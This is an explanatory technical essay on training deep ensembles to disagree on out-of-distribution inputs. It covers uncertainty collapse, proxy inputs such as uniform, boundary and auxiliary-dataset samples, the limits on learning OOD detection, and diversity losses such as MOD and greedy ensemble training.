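# Training ensembles to disagree on unfamiliar inputs: widened Gaussian sampling and other stand-ins for out-of-distribution data

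## Why an ensemble can agree where it has no data

A deep ensemble combines the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same task and data, each starting from different random weights. Engineers use ensembles partly because the combined prediction tends to be more accurate than a single network's, and partly because disagreement between the networks can warn that a prediction is unreliable. If the networks give similar answers for an input, the user takes the prediction to be reliable. If the answers diverge, the user can discount the prediction, collect more data or pass the case to a person.

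Such a warning matters most on inputs that do not look like the training data. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce its errors on the training examples, so nothing in it makes the members of an ensemble differ on OOD inputs, although in practice they often do. One remedy is to add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) that rewards members for disagreeing on substitute inputs, such as samples from a Gaussian fitted to the training data and then widened.

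### Disagreement as a sign of missing data

The standard recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains several networks, five by default, each on the whole training set. Older ensembles often trained each member on a different random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. The members therefore differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data.

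A prediction can be uncertain because the labels are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there is too little data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only the epistemic kind. If half of all readers take a smudged digit for a 1 and half for a 7, it stays ambiguous however many digits one collects. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, state the classical reason for treating disagreement among ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited data, all members should converge on the same prediction, so where they still differ, data must be scarce. This argument supports inferring missing data from disagreement, but not inferring sufficient data from agreement, which is what a user does when trusting a confident ensemble.

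Close to the training data, disagreement between networks is a good estimate of their error. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on identical data with different random seeds and counted how often the two chose different labels for new, unlabelled images. The networks' actual error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times this disagreement rate. They also proved that the two rates are equal on average whenever the ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. On a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the two rates stayed roughly equal for pretrained networks under most changes of style, but not under three, including the change from photographs to sketches.

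*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) adds further support, reporting that randomness in training contributed more to estimated epistemic uncertainty than randomness in data sampling. The deep ensemble's estimate of the training contribution correlated at about 0.95 with a reference estimate.

### The measures

In regression, where the target is a number, each member m outputs a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x) for input x. The ensemble's total variance splits into two parts:

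total variance = average of the σₘ²(x) + variance of the μₘ(x)

The ensemble estimates aleatoric uncertainty as the average of its members' noise estimates, and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of their predicted means. This variance is zero when all members predict the same mean.

In classification each member outputs a probability for every class, and the usual measure of disagreement is mutual information. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely:

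mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of the members' H

Suppose an ensemble has two members and must choose between two classes. If one member predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.056 nats. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.64 nats. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The members now agree that the two classes are equally likely, as they should on the smudged digit.

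Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores a prediction against the true answer, and lower is better. For classification it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For regression with a Gaussian prediction it is, up to a constant,

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Dividing the squared error by σ² makes the loss large when the model is confident and wrong. If a prediction misses by 1, the loss is 0.5 when the model gave a standard deviation of 1, and about 48 when it gave 0.1.

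Two further measures test whether an uncertainty score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) fixes a threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then counts the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Lower is better. (Some papers swap the two roles and count OOD inputs as the positives.)

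### Unfamiliar inputs, and what to do with them

How hard an OOD input is to notice depends on its kind. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes might be shown a photograph of a dog, which belongs to none of its classes. Far OOD inputs, such as an image of random pixel noise, hardly resemble the training data at all. Natural distribution shift arises in use, as when a diagnostic model developed at one hospital starts to receive scans from another hospital's machines. Researchers call this example covariate shift because the inputs look different but the correct labels keep their meaning.

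The two cases call for different responses. None of the classifier's labels would be correct for the dog, so the best it can do is flag the input. At the second hospital, flagging every scan would be useless, because the doctors want a correct diagnosis with a reliable estimate of confidence. AUC and FPR95 measure how well a method flags inputs, while accuracy and NLL on the shifted inputs measure how good its predictions are. A method can do well on one pair of metrics and badly on the other.

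Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) emphasize this distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on cats, trucks and airplanes, then tested whether dogs could be flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector that measured distance in the network's internal features scored an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, scores based on the model's own confidence failed to flag more than 60% of OOD images on average at the FPR95 threshold.

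Their objection to epistemic uncertainty is more basic. It cannot be the same thing as being out of distribution, because with unlimited in-distribution data a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist. This seems right for models whose uncertainty comes only from having seen too little data, but a loss term that rewards disagreement on chosen inputs adds another source of uncertainty.

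### Uncertainty collapse

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, gave the name uncertainty collapse to the failure in which members happen to agree far from the data, so that the ensemble looks confident without any nearby examples to support it. They showed it on a problem small enough to plot. The true function is a rising line with two waves on top,

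y = 0.3x + 0.3 sin(2πx) + 0.3 sin(4πx) + noise,

and the training points come from only two limited stretches of the x-axis. That leaves a gap in the middle and empty regions on the outside. Four small networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 units, learned a mean and a variance by minimising NLL. To the left of the data, where the ensemble had seen nothing, its 95% confidence band stayed narrow. Jain and colleagues then trained 120 networks of the same design, and the band was still too narrow there. Four networks with an added reward for disagreement did better than the 120: their band widened both on the left and in the central gap.

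The name "collapse" by "chance" fits small ensembles better than it fits the result with 120 networks. Suppose the members' predictions at some remote point were independent draws from a normal distribution. The sample variance of four draws falls below a quarter of the true variance about 14% of the time, so an ensemble of four would look falsely confident at a fair number of places. With 120 draws this practically never happens. If the large ensemble is overconfident too, its members must tend to extrapolate in the same way.

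The networks' design suggests one such tendency. Their hidden units are rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, so beyond a certain distance from the data each network computes a straight line. The output then goes through a sigmoid, which flattens out at fixed upper and lower limits, so any two members whose lines slope the same way approach the same limit. This explanation is a guess, but adding members does not remove the tendency, whatever its cause.

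Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, describe the problem using the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over all functions weighted by how well they fit the data and any prior assumptions. Each member of a deep ensemble learns to fit the data separately. No step checks whether the members together represent the range of functions that the data allow, so Tiulpin and Blaschko call the approximation "uncontrolled". For example, if the plausible functions form a single peak with a long tail, the members can all end up near the peak and miss the tail. Members can compute nearly the same function even though their different random starts give them different weights.

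Dern and colleagues reach a still more sceptical conclusion for a simplified model, the random-feature regressor, in which training fits only the last layer. They consider the case where each regressor has more features than there are data points, as large networks have more weights than examples. Under mild conditions, they prove, the average of infinitely many such regressors equals a single regressor h∞ of infinite width. The variance among members h is then

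variance at x = expected value of (h(x) − h∞(x))²

which is the amount by which a prediction would change if the model had more capacity. Only under special assumptions about the features does this match a Bayesian measure of uncertainty that depends on where the data lie. With six training points and 200 rectified linear features, the two curves differed substantially across the input range. Real networks also learn their features, so the theorem does not transfer directly, but it removes any general guarantee that disagreement follows the lack of data.

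*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for real image classifiers. It confirmed that ensembles disagree more on shifted photographs than on the original test set, but the difference almost disappeared when the comparison was limited to inputs on which the individual members were, on average, equally uncertain. For shifts as mild as these, disagreement added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

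### Loss of diversity in larger models

In a second kind of collapse, disagreement declines generally as networks get larger, rather than by chance at particular inputs. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) widened small networks that classify handwritten digits and found that mutual information, a measure of disagreement, fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed the same. Kirsch tentatively suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts, and that averages over large groups resemble one another. It is less clear whether this harms detection in practice. The AUC for telling digits from clothing rose slightly with width, but grouping 24 photograph classifiers into ever larger sub-ensembles lowered the AUC for detecting images of house numbers. A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly,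 and it can still do so when disagreement shrinks overall.

The most detailed measurements for language models come from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which compared models that differ in their random seed or, in some cases, in details of training. Disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between about 0.08 and 0.20, so making the models ten times larger reduces it by roughly 17% to 37%. Errors that all members share never show up as disagreement, but they shrank faster with size, so disagreement revealed a larger fraction of the total error in larger models. Disagreement also rose, as a user would hope, on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

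Disagreement fell more when members shared training to save compute. Few groups have the compute to train a large model several times from scratch, so members may instead share most of a run before they branch. According to the law fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, branching halfway through removes about 63% of the disagreement found between independent runs, and branching with a tenth of the run left removes about 82%. When members branched from a late checkpoint (a saved, partly trained model) and then trained only small added adapters, they disagreed two to four times less than members that branched from the same checkpoint and trained all their weights. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2025) reports an extreme case in image classifiers with one shared body and 100 separate output layers. In some experiments, long training reduced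 the diversity among the 100 output layers almost to zero.

Training members independently does not guarantee that they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained graph neural networks, which process data such as road networks, converge on very similar functions. They still agreed under covariate shift, where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved negative log-likelihood by less than 3%. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) nevertheless ranks full deep ensembles as the standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates. It lists as an open question whether this collapse toward similar functions can be counteracted in large models without the prohibitive computing resources that full ensembles need.

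Increasing disagreement is not enough on its own. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a diversity penalty modelled on negative correlation learning, an older method that pushes members' predictions apart on the training data. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual members became worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

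## Why training should include inputs from unseen regions

A diversity penalty on the training data rewards members for disagreeing on the very inputs whose labels tell them what to predict, so it is no surprise that it made them worse. The place for disagreement is elsewhere, and there the ordinary training loss has no hold. It is an average over the training distribution,

loss = ∫ p(x) · error(x) dx,

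where p(x) is the density of training inputs and error(x) is the expected error at input x. Wherever p(x) is zero, the network's output can be anything without changing the loss. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, draw the consequence for uncertainty: this kind of training controls it only in distribution, unless the training also includes OOD data.

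A trained network gives an output for every input, including inputs far from its training data. In an ordinary network, those outputs depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, none of which were chosen with unfamiliar inputs in mind. An engineer who wants the network to be uncertain on such inputs has to impose that uncertainty by training on samples from outside the data (the proxy inputs), using a prior over functions that already favours uncertainty, or choosing an architecture whose design makes its outputs uncertain far from the data.

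Bayesian inference alone does not ensure that a model is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model class with only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. If g generated the data, a few observations rule out h, and the model is then certain everywhere, including at inputs unlike any it has seen. Real networks can represent far more functions, but that does not ensure that their priors do better. In the limit of infinite width, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian), and inference can be exact. D'Angelo and Henning found that even with exact inference, common architectures produced uncertainty that did not reflect where the data lay, so the fault was in the prior rather than in the approximations that practical Bayesian methods make.

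Samples are the most direct remedy, but they raise the question of which unseen inputs to use.

### The whole input space

If nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like, sampling from everywhere seems the cautious choice. Jain and colleagues justify it with a theorem. They measure the mismatch between a future OOD distribution P and the proxy distribution Q by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

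KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where p and q here are the probabilities under P and Q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it is large when P favours inputs that Q rarely produces. The theorem states that the uniform distribution is the Q with the smallest worst case over all possible P.

Suppose the space contains N inputs. If Q is uniform, q(x) = 1/N, and the divergence equals log N minus the entropy of P. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence is at most log N, which it reaches when P puts all its probability on a single input. Any other Q must give some input x′ a probability below 1/N, because its probabilities sum to one. If P puts all its probability on x′, the divergence is −log q(x′), which exceeds log N. Every non-uniform Q therefore has a larger worst-case divergence than the uniform Q.

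For continuous inputs, Jain and colleagues restrict P and Q to densities within fixed bounds and say only that the proof is similar. If the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is b, the worst P on a region of volume V has density b on a patch of volume 1/b and lies log(bV) from the uniform distribution. Without the upper bound, P could be arbitrarily narrow, and every Q would have an infinite worst case.

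A divergence of log N corresponds to a factor of N, so if the ensemble is falsely confident on a small fraction of uniformly drawn inputs, false confidence can be up to N times as common under the worst P. Whether this is tolerable depends on the size of the space. One problem Jain and colleagues studied was predicting how strongly a protein binds to an eight-base DNA sequence. There are about 32,000 such sequences, counting a sequence and its reverse complement as one, so the worst case is about 10.4 nats. Training can cover all of a space this small, and a hundred thousand uniform draws would hit roughly 95% of it.

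A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. That makes 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images and a worst case of about 17,000 nats. The uniform distribution is still minimax-optimal, but this means only that every alternative has a worse worst case. Networks can generalise from an input to its neighbours, so training may not need to include each exact image, but in practice every uniform draw looks like television static. The chance that one lands within 32 levels of a given photograph in all 3,072 numbers is around 10⁻¹⁸²⁹.

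The worst case is also an odd one to plan for, since in it the model receives the same input forever. Suppose instead that an engineer can list m kinds of shift that might occur and sample from each. An equal mixture of them gives every input at least 1/m of the probability that any single shift gives it, so no shift on the list is further than log m from the mixture. With a hundred shifts, that limit is 4.6 nats, and an ensemble that is falsely confident on 0.1% of inputs from the mixture is falsely confident on at most 10% of inputs from any one shift. The theorem of Jain and colleagues supports uniform sampling when nothing is known about the likely inputs, but in high dimensions even rough knowledge of them is far more useful than the theorem's guarantee.

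### The boundary of the data

Many input spaces are unbounded, so no uniform distribution over them exists. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) address this problem in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*. They hypothesize that requiring uncertainty near the edge of the training data is enough, because the uncertainty will spread to the rest of the space. Proxy inputs are then easy to make by adding noise to training inputs. They offer no proof, and base the hypothesis on earlier work and their own regression experiments.

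Whether the effect should spread depends on how networks extrapolate. Like the small networks of Jain and colleagues, any network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) eventually becomes linear as the input moves outward in a fixed direction, because the network is linear within each of finitely many regions and the outermost regions extend forever. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks do this quickly along any direction from the origin once the input is outside the training range. This argument does not cover smooth activation functions such as the GELU, a relative of the ReLU. A single GELU unit flattens to zero on one side, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a GELU network diverged on both sides of its data.

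In classifiers, these straight lines lead to high confidence far from the training data. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities, e^{f_k} / Σ e^{f_r}. If each score is a straight line in the distance from the origin, the probability of the class whose score rises fastest tends to 1 as that distance grows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this happens along almost every direction. They assume that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, and consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. Rescaling the scores after training does not help, because the gap between them still grows without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels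 have a fixed range, but high confidence far from the data can still occur within that range.

Training on boundary samples may not prevent overconfidence far from the data. Suppose there are two classes, and d(t) is the gap between their scores at distance t from the centre of the data. Proxy inputs fill the band from t = 3 to t = 4, and training keeps the gap there between −0.1 and 0.1, so that neither class gets a probability above 52.5%. If d is linear from t = 3 outward, it can rise from −0.1 to 0.1 across the band and reach 5.3 at t = 30. The classifier is then 99.5% confident far beyond its training inputs, even though it does almost perfectly on the proxy inputs.

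Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a ReLU classifier on two clouds of points in a plane, centred 20 units apart, with proxy inputs packed closely around the clouds. They trained it to give both classes equal probability on the proxies, then tested it across a square 100 units wide. It was highly confident at many points far from the training data. A classifier with sigmoid units had the same problem, but less severely. The problem disappeared when proxies filled the whole square during training.

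The overconfidence on distant inputs also disappeared when Vernekar and colleagues used only boundary proxies but assigned them to a separate "reject" class. Distant test points were then classified as rejects. This fits the picture in which class scores change along straight lines far from the data. The reject class's score now rises fastest with distance, so the network becomes more confident that the input is foreign. Vernekar and colleagues don't claim that training must produce this result, and the proxies have to surround the data. A generative network they trained to produce boundary points covered only part of the boundary.

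The same geometry helps an ensemble doing regression. Far from the data, the difference between two members' predictions changes linearly with distance, so unless their slopes happen to match, the gap grows in proportion to the distance and the variance grows with its square. Disagreement at the boundary of the data tends to continue farther out. The models of Hafner and colleagues had this advantage because they used leaky ReLUs, which are also piecewise linear, and placed their uncertainty on the weights of the last layer. Their success in regression is therefore weak evidence about how well their method would work for classification.

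Even in regression, two members that differ at the boundary of the training data can agree further out, where their lines cross. If the output passes through a sigmoid, as in the one-dimensional example of Jain and colleagues, it is bounded, so the members' predictions cannot keep moving apart. In classification, each member eventually grows confident in some class, so members continue to disagree only where they favour different classes. On this reasoning, boundary samples should work better when they teach members to favour different answers than when they teach each member to spread its probability evenly, though none of these experiments tests that directly. The idea that disagreement spreads outward also doesn't help much with near-OOD images, which lie among the training images rather than beyond them.

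### The region where the model will be used

A third reason is that a deployed model may have to make predictions in unseen regions. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, train networks under a prior over functions. The user picks a Gaussian process that expresses beliefs about the function, such as its smoothness or periodicity, and the training objective penalises the network for deviating from it. The exact penalty covers the whole function and generally has no closed form, so they compute it at a finite set of inputs, called context points. They write that these points should cover the places where the deployed model might plausibly have to make predictions.

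A prior over functions does not fully replace samples, because the penalty for departing from it is computed at chosen context points. Cinquin and colleagues show that this penalty never exceeds the true one. Between the points, the network can depart from the prior without being penalized. D'Angelo and Henning describe a similar limit for methods that shape the prior over the weights to give the functions desirable properties, since current methods do this only on a part of the input space that the user has specified. With a standard network, then, someone must still decide where a prior over functions should apply.

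Cinquin and colleagues list the usual choices as uniform samples from a bounded region, the training inputs, and inputs from other datasets. They generally use uniform samples but switch to other datasets for some high-dimensional inputs, which fits the counting argument above. In their image tests, detection was better with real characters than with random noise.

Of the three answers, this one makes the best use of knowledge about future inputs. A hospital that expects a new scanner, for example, can collect unlabelled scans from it. But the approach fails for inputs that no one foresaw, such as examples of an unexpected fault. Another problem arises when the region of use overlaps the training data. A reward for disagreement works against fitting the labels wherever proxies and training data share a region. A Gaussian process prior avoids this problem because the data override the prior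 wherever there are enough of them, so Cinquin and colleagues need not assume that context points are out-of-distribution.

### What in-distribution data cannot teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use learning theory to study whether any method can learn to recognise OOD inputs from in-distribution data alone. The learner sees only in-distribution examples and must later sort a mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a family of such problems if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, at a rate that holds across the family.

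OOD detection is not learnable over the family of all possible problems, because in-distribution and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose both are distributed uniformly on the same interval. The best rule is then to accept every input if less than half of the stream will be OOD, and to reject every input if more than half will be. A learner trained only on in-distribution inputs cannot determine which rule to use.

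Even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs never overlap, a learner cannot in general learn to tell them apart, because a finite sample does not reveal where the training distribution ends. Any input that falls between two training examples could be in or out of distribution. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a finite space helps only because a learner can eventually see practically all in-distribution inputs and reject the rest. That is feasible with 32,000 DNA sequences but not with 10⁷³⁹⁸ images.

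Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more positive conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can depend on the problem. Detection is then learnable if a margin τ separates the in-distribution and OOD data, though not merely if they don't overlap. Their method accepts a region only if no OOD distribution compatible with the sample could reach it, which here means accepting everything within τ of a training example. If the in-distribution inputs also fit inside a region of known size, one sample size suffices for all problems, though the number of balls of radius τ needed to fill that region generally grows exponentially with the dimension. An assumption of smooth densities can replace the margin.

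A margin is a good description of far OOD inputs but not of near ones. Natural distribution shift may not have a margin, since many scans from the second hospital could have come from the first. These theorems are about detecting OOD inputs, so they do not rule out good predictions under natural shift. They do rule out a detector that works against every kind of OOD input, and Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one. Every successful method must assume something about where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and proxy inputs are a way to specify that assumption with examples.

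### Proxy training as a density ratio

Once proxy inputs are available, detection turns into an ordinary two-class problem. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out its solution. Let p(x) be the density of the training inputs, q(x) that of the proxy inputs, and λ the number of proxy inputs per training input. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a network trained to tell the two apart assigns x the in-distribution probability

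r(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λ q(x)),

which rises and falls with the ratio p(x)/q(x). They show that several detectors with quite different training objectives rank inputs by this same ratio. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on an auxiliary dataset, combines the ratio with the classifier's own confidence. Its ideal probability for class y among K classes is

r(x) · p(y | x) + (1 − r(x)) / K.

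If the proxies are uniform noise, q(x) is constant, and the ratio reduces to the density of the training data. Density-based detectors are known to be weak on images. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns little about photographs of other things by learning to tell photographs from static. In the ideal case, the proxy distribution justified by the minimax theorem therefore leads to a score that works poorly on images.

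A reward for disagreement depends on the same ratio, at least in a simple case. Suppose the loss is the members' average squared error on the training data minus γ times the variance of their predictions on proxy inputs. The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. At an input x with true value f(x) and mean prediction μ̄(x), the loss is therefore, apart from label noise,

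p(x) · (μ̄(x) − f(x))² + (p(x) − γ q(x)) · variance(x).

The best variance is zero where p(x) exceeds γq(x), and as large as the output limits allow where p(x) is below γq(x). Where both densities are zero, the variance doesn't affect the loss, just as it didn't without proxies. A real network is too smooth to switch this sharply, but the formula shows how the term affects variance and why γ must be small when the proxies overlap the data.

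Even an ideal detector can miss shifts that the proxies do not represent, because its output depends on the proxy density. If the training density at some input is 0.001 and λ is 1, the detector gives that input a 1% probability of being in-distribution when the proxy density there is 0.1, and a 99% probability when it is 0.00001. Only the engineer's choice of proxies differs between the two cases. Where both densities are practically zero, the samples do not determine the answer, and the output again depends on how the network extrapolates.

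Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs from the large OpenImages collection as proxies for OOD data. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector wrongly accepted at the FPR95 threshold. The discriminator shares its internal features with a classifier, but its score is just the ratio.

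| OOD test images | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 60.4 | 54.1 | 77.5 |

The gain was large on noise and house numbers, although neither was among the proxies. On CIFAR-100, the near OOD case, outlier exposure barely improved on the ordinary classifier, and the pure ratio was clearly worse than using no proxies. When the two CIFAR sets swapped roles, outlier exposure accepted 84.6% of the near OOD images, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary classifier. Training on proxy photographs helped with inputs that differ from the training data in obvious ways, but hardly at all with inputs that differ only in what they depict.

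### Methods that avoid proxy inputs

If the choice of proxies matters this much, it is tempting to do without them. The most developed alternative is a distance-aware network, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data by design. The model for it is an older architecture, the radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds to one training point and fades with distance from it. Hein and colleagues prove that such a classifier becomes undecided far away. Let s be the rate at which the units fade and A the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Once the squared distance to the nearest training point exceeds

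(1/s) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) ),

every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, s = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, all probabilities are between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6.

Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel behave the same way. The kernel sets the correlation between the function's values at two inputs to exp(−distance²/2l²), where l is a length the user chooses. After one noiseless observation, the variance is zero at the observed point, 63% of its original value at distance l, and almost 100% at 3l. Modern versions put a Gaussian process layer on top of a deep network and constrain the layers below so that distant inputs stay far apart in the network's features.

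Methods that don't use samples from unseen regions assume that an input's distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar it is. This often fails in pixel space, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change it more than replacing the object would. In feature space, it depends on which features the model learned. Li and colleagues' detector, which could hardly tell dogs from the training classes, measured distances in feature space. D'Angelo and Henning add that uncertainty on OOD inputs can conflict with good generalisation. For example, if a function is known to be a straight line, two exact points are enough to predict it everywhere, but a model that becomes uncertain a short distance from the data doesn't use this knowledge.

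Randomised prior functions keep the ensemble and change what each member computes. Every member is the sum of two networks:

prediction = trained network(x) + β · fixed random network(x).

Each member has its own random part, which never changes. Near the data, the trained part learns to cancel the random part, so all members fit the labels. Further away, nothing forces the cancellation to continue, so the different random parts should make the members' predictions differ, by an amount that depends on β. For linear models, this recipe draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if suitable noise is added to the labels. For deep networks, it assumes that the trained part does not go on cancelling the random part outside the data, and that random networks vary in the directions that matter. D'Angelo and Henning's results on common architectures give reason to doubt the second assumption.

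Training can also include a loss term that penalises members whose input gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input feature) point the same way at the training inputs. Two members can then agree on every training example but rely on different features, such as colour and shape, so they disagree when those features no longer occur together.

Rewarding members for having different gradients at training inputs is close to using boundary proxies with very little noise, although it appears to avoid proxies. If two members agree at a training input and have gradients g₁ and g₂ there, adding small random noise of variance s² to every input dimension makes the expected squared difference between their predictions s²‖g₁ − g₂‖². The method therefore relies on the same assumption as Hafner and colleagues, that differences taught near the data persist farther away. Along directions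 in which the training data vary densely, the labels already determine the slope, so members can differ only in the remaining directions.

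## How a loss term rewards disagreement

A disagreement term uses only the members' predictions on the proxy inputs, so those inputs need no labels. Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), the method of Jain and colleagues, trains all members together and rewards the variance of their predictions. Tiulpin and Blaschko train the members one after another and reward each new one for its distance from those already trained. Both methods keep a separate training loss for each member, so the other members' predictions can't offset its errors on the training data.

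### Variance as the reward

MOD minimises

loss = average of the members' NLL on training data − γ · (average variance of the μₘ(x) over proxy inputs),

where μₘ(x) is the mean that member m predicts and γ is a positive number chosen by the user. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples and an equal number of uniformly sampled proxy inputs.
2. Run every member on both batches.
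3. Compute each member's NLL on the training examples, and the variance of the members' means at each proxy input.
4. Adjust each member's weights to lower its NLL minus γ times the variance.

In an ensemble of M members with mean prediction μ̄, the derivative of the variance with respect to member m's prediction μₘ is (2/M)(μₘ − μ̄). Rewarding variance on proxy inputs therefore pushes each member's prediction away from the mean, and the push gets stronger as the prediction moves farther out. Proxy inputs have no labels to pull the prediction back. If the network can separate proxy inputs from training inputs, only a limit on its output stops the disagreement from growing, which is why Jain and colleagues assume targets scaled to a bounded range.

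Negative correlation learning, the older method that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adapted for language models, looks different at first. It adds a penalty on the training data of

Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄) · Σₘ′≠ₘ (μₘ′ − μ̄),

which is large when members err in the same direction. But deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the inner sum equals −(μₘ − μ̄), and the whole penalty is −M times the variance. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, recount that researchers treated correlation and variance as rival definitions of diversity until a proof showed that they differ only by a scaling factor. MOD and negative correlation learning thus reward the same quantity at different inputs. Jain and colleagues also tested a variant, MOD-in, that measures the variance at the training inputs. They warn that it may leave the ensemble uncontrolled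 at points far from any training example.

### From a posterior to the greedy loss

The greedy method trains its first member in the ordinary way. Each later member k minimises

training loss + weight decay + log Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ exp( −(λ/M) · dⱼ² ),

where dⱼ² is the average squared distance, over proxy inputs, between the outputs of the new member and those of earlier member j. Weight decay is the usual penalty on large weights, M is the planned size of the ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the term. The logarithm falls as the distances grow.

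Tiulpin and Blaschko derive this loss from p(z), the Bayesian posterior over functions z. An ensemble consists of only M functions, so they place a smooth bump, or kernel, around each one and average them:

q(z) = (1/M) Σⱼ Kⱼ(z), with Kⱼ(z) proportional to exp(−λ · distance(z, zⱼ)²).

This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way of turning a few points into a density, applied here to functions. A good ensemble is one whose q lies close to p. They measure closeness by an f-divergence,

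D(p‖q) = ∫ f( p(z)/q(z) ) q(z) dz,

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different divergences, including both directions of the KL divergence.

Their main theorem states that, for a fixed M, the negative of any f-divergence is submodular in the set of members. Submodularity means diminishing returns, so adding a given function to a small ensemble improves the fit at least as much as adding it to a larger ensemble that contains the small one. At each step, the random greedy algorithm picks one function at random from the M candidates that would improve the fit most. For submodular problems in general, this guarantees about 1/e, or 37%, of the best possible value, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 49.1% on all such problems.

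The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the value in question is the distance from the worst possible divergence. In terms of the divergence itself, it reads

achieved divergence ≤ 0.37 · (best possible) + 0.63 · (worst possible).

If the best ensemble has a divergence of 1 and the worst has 100, the algorithm guarantees only a divergence of at most about 64. Tiulpin and Blaschko acknowledge that the worst case can dominate the bound when the set of candidate functions is poor.

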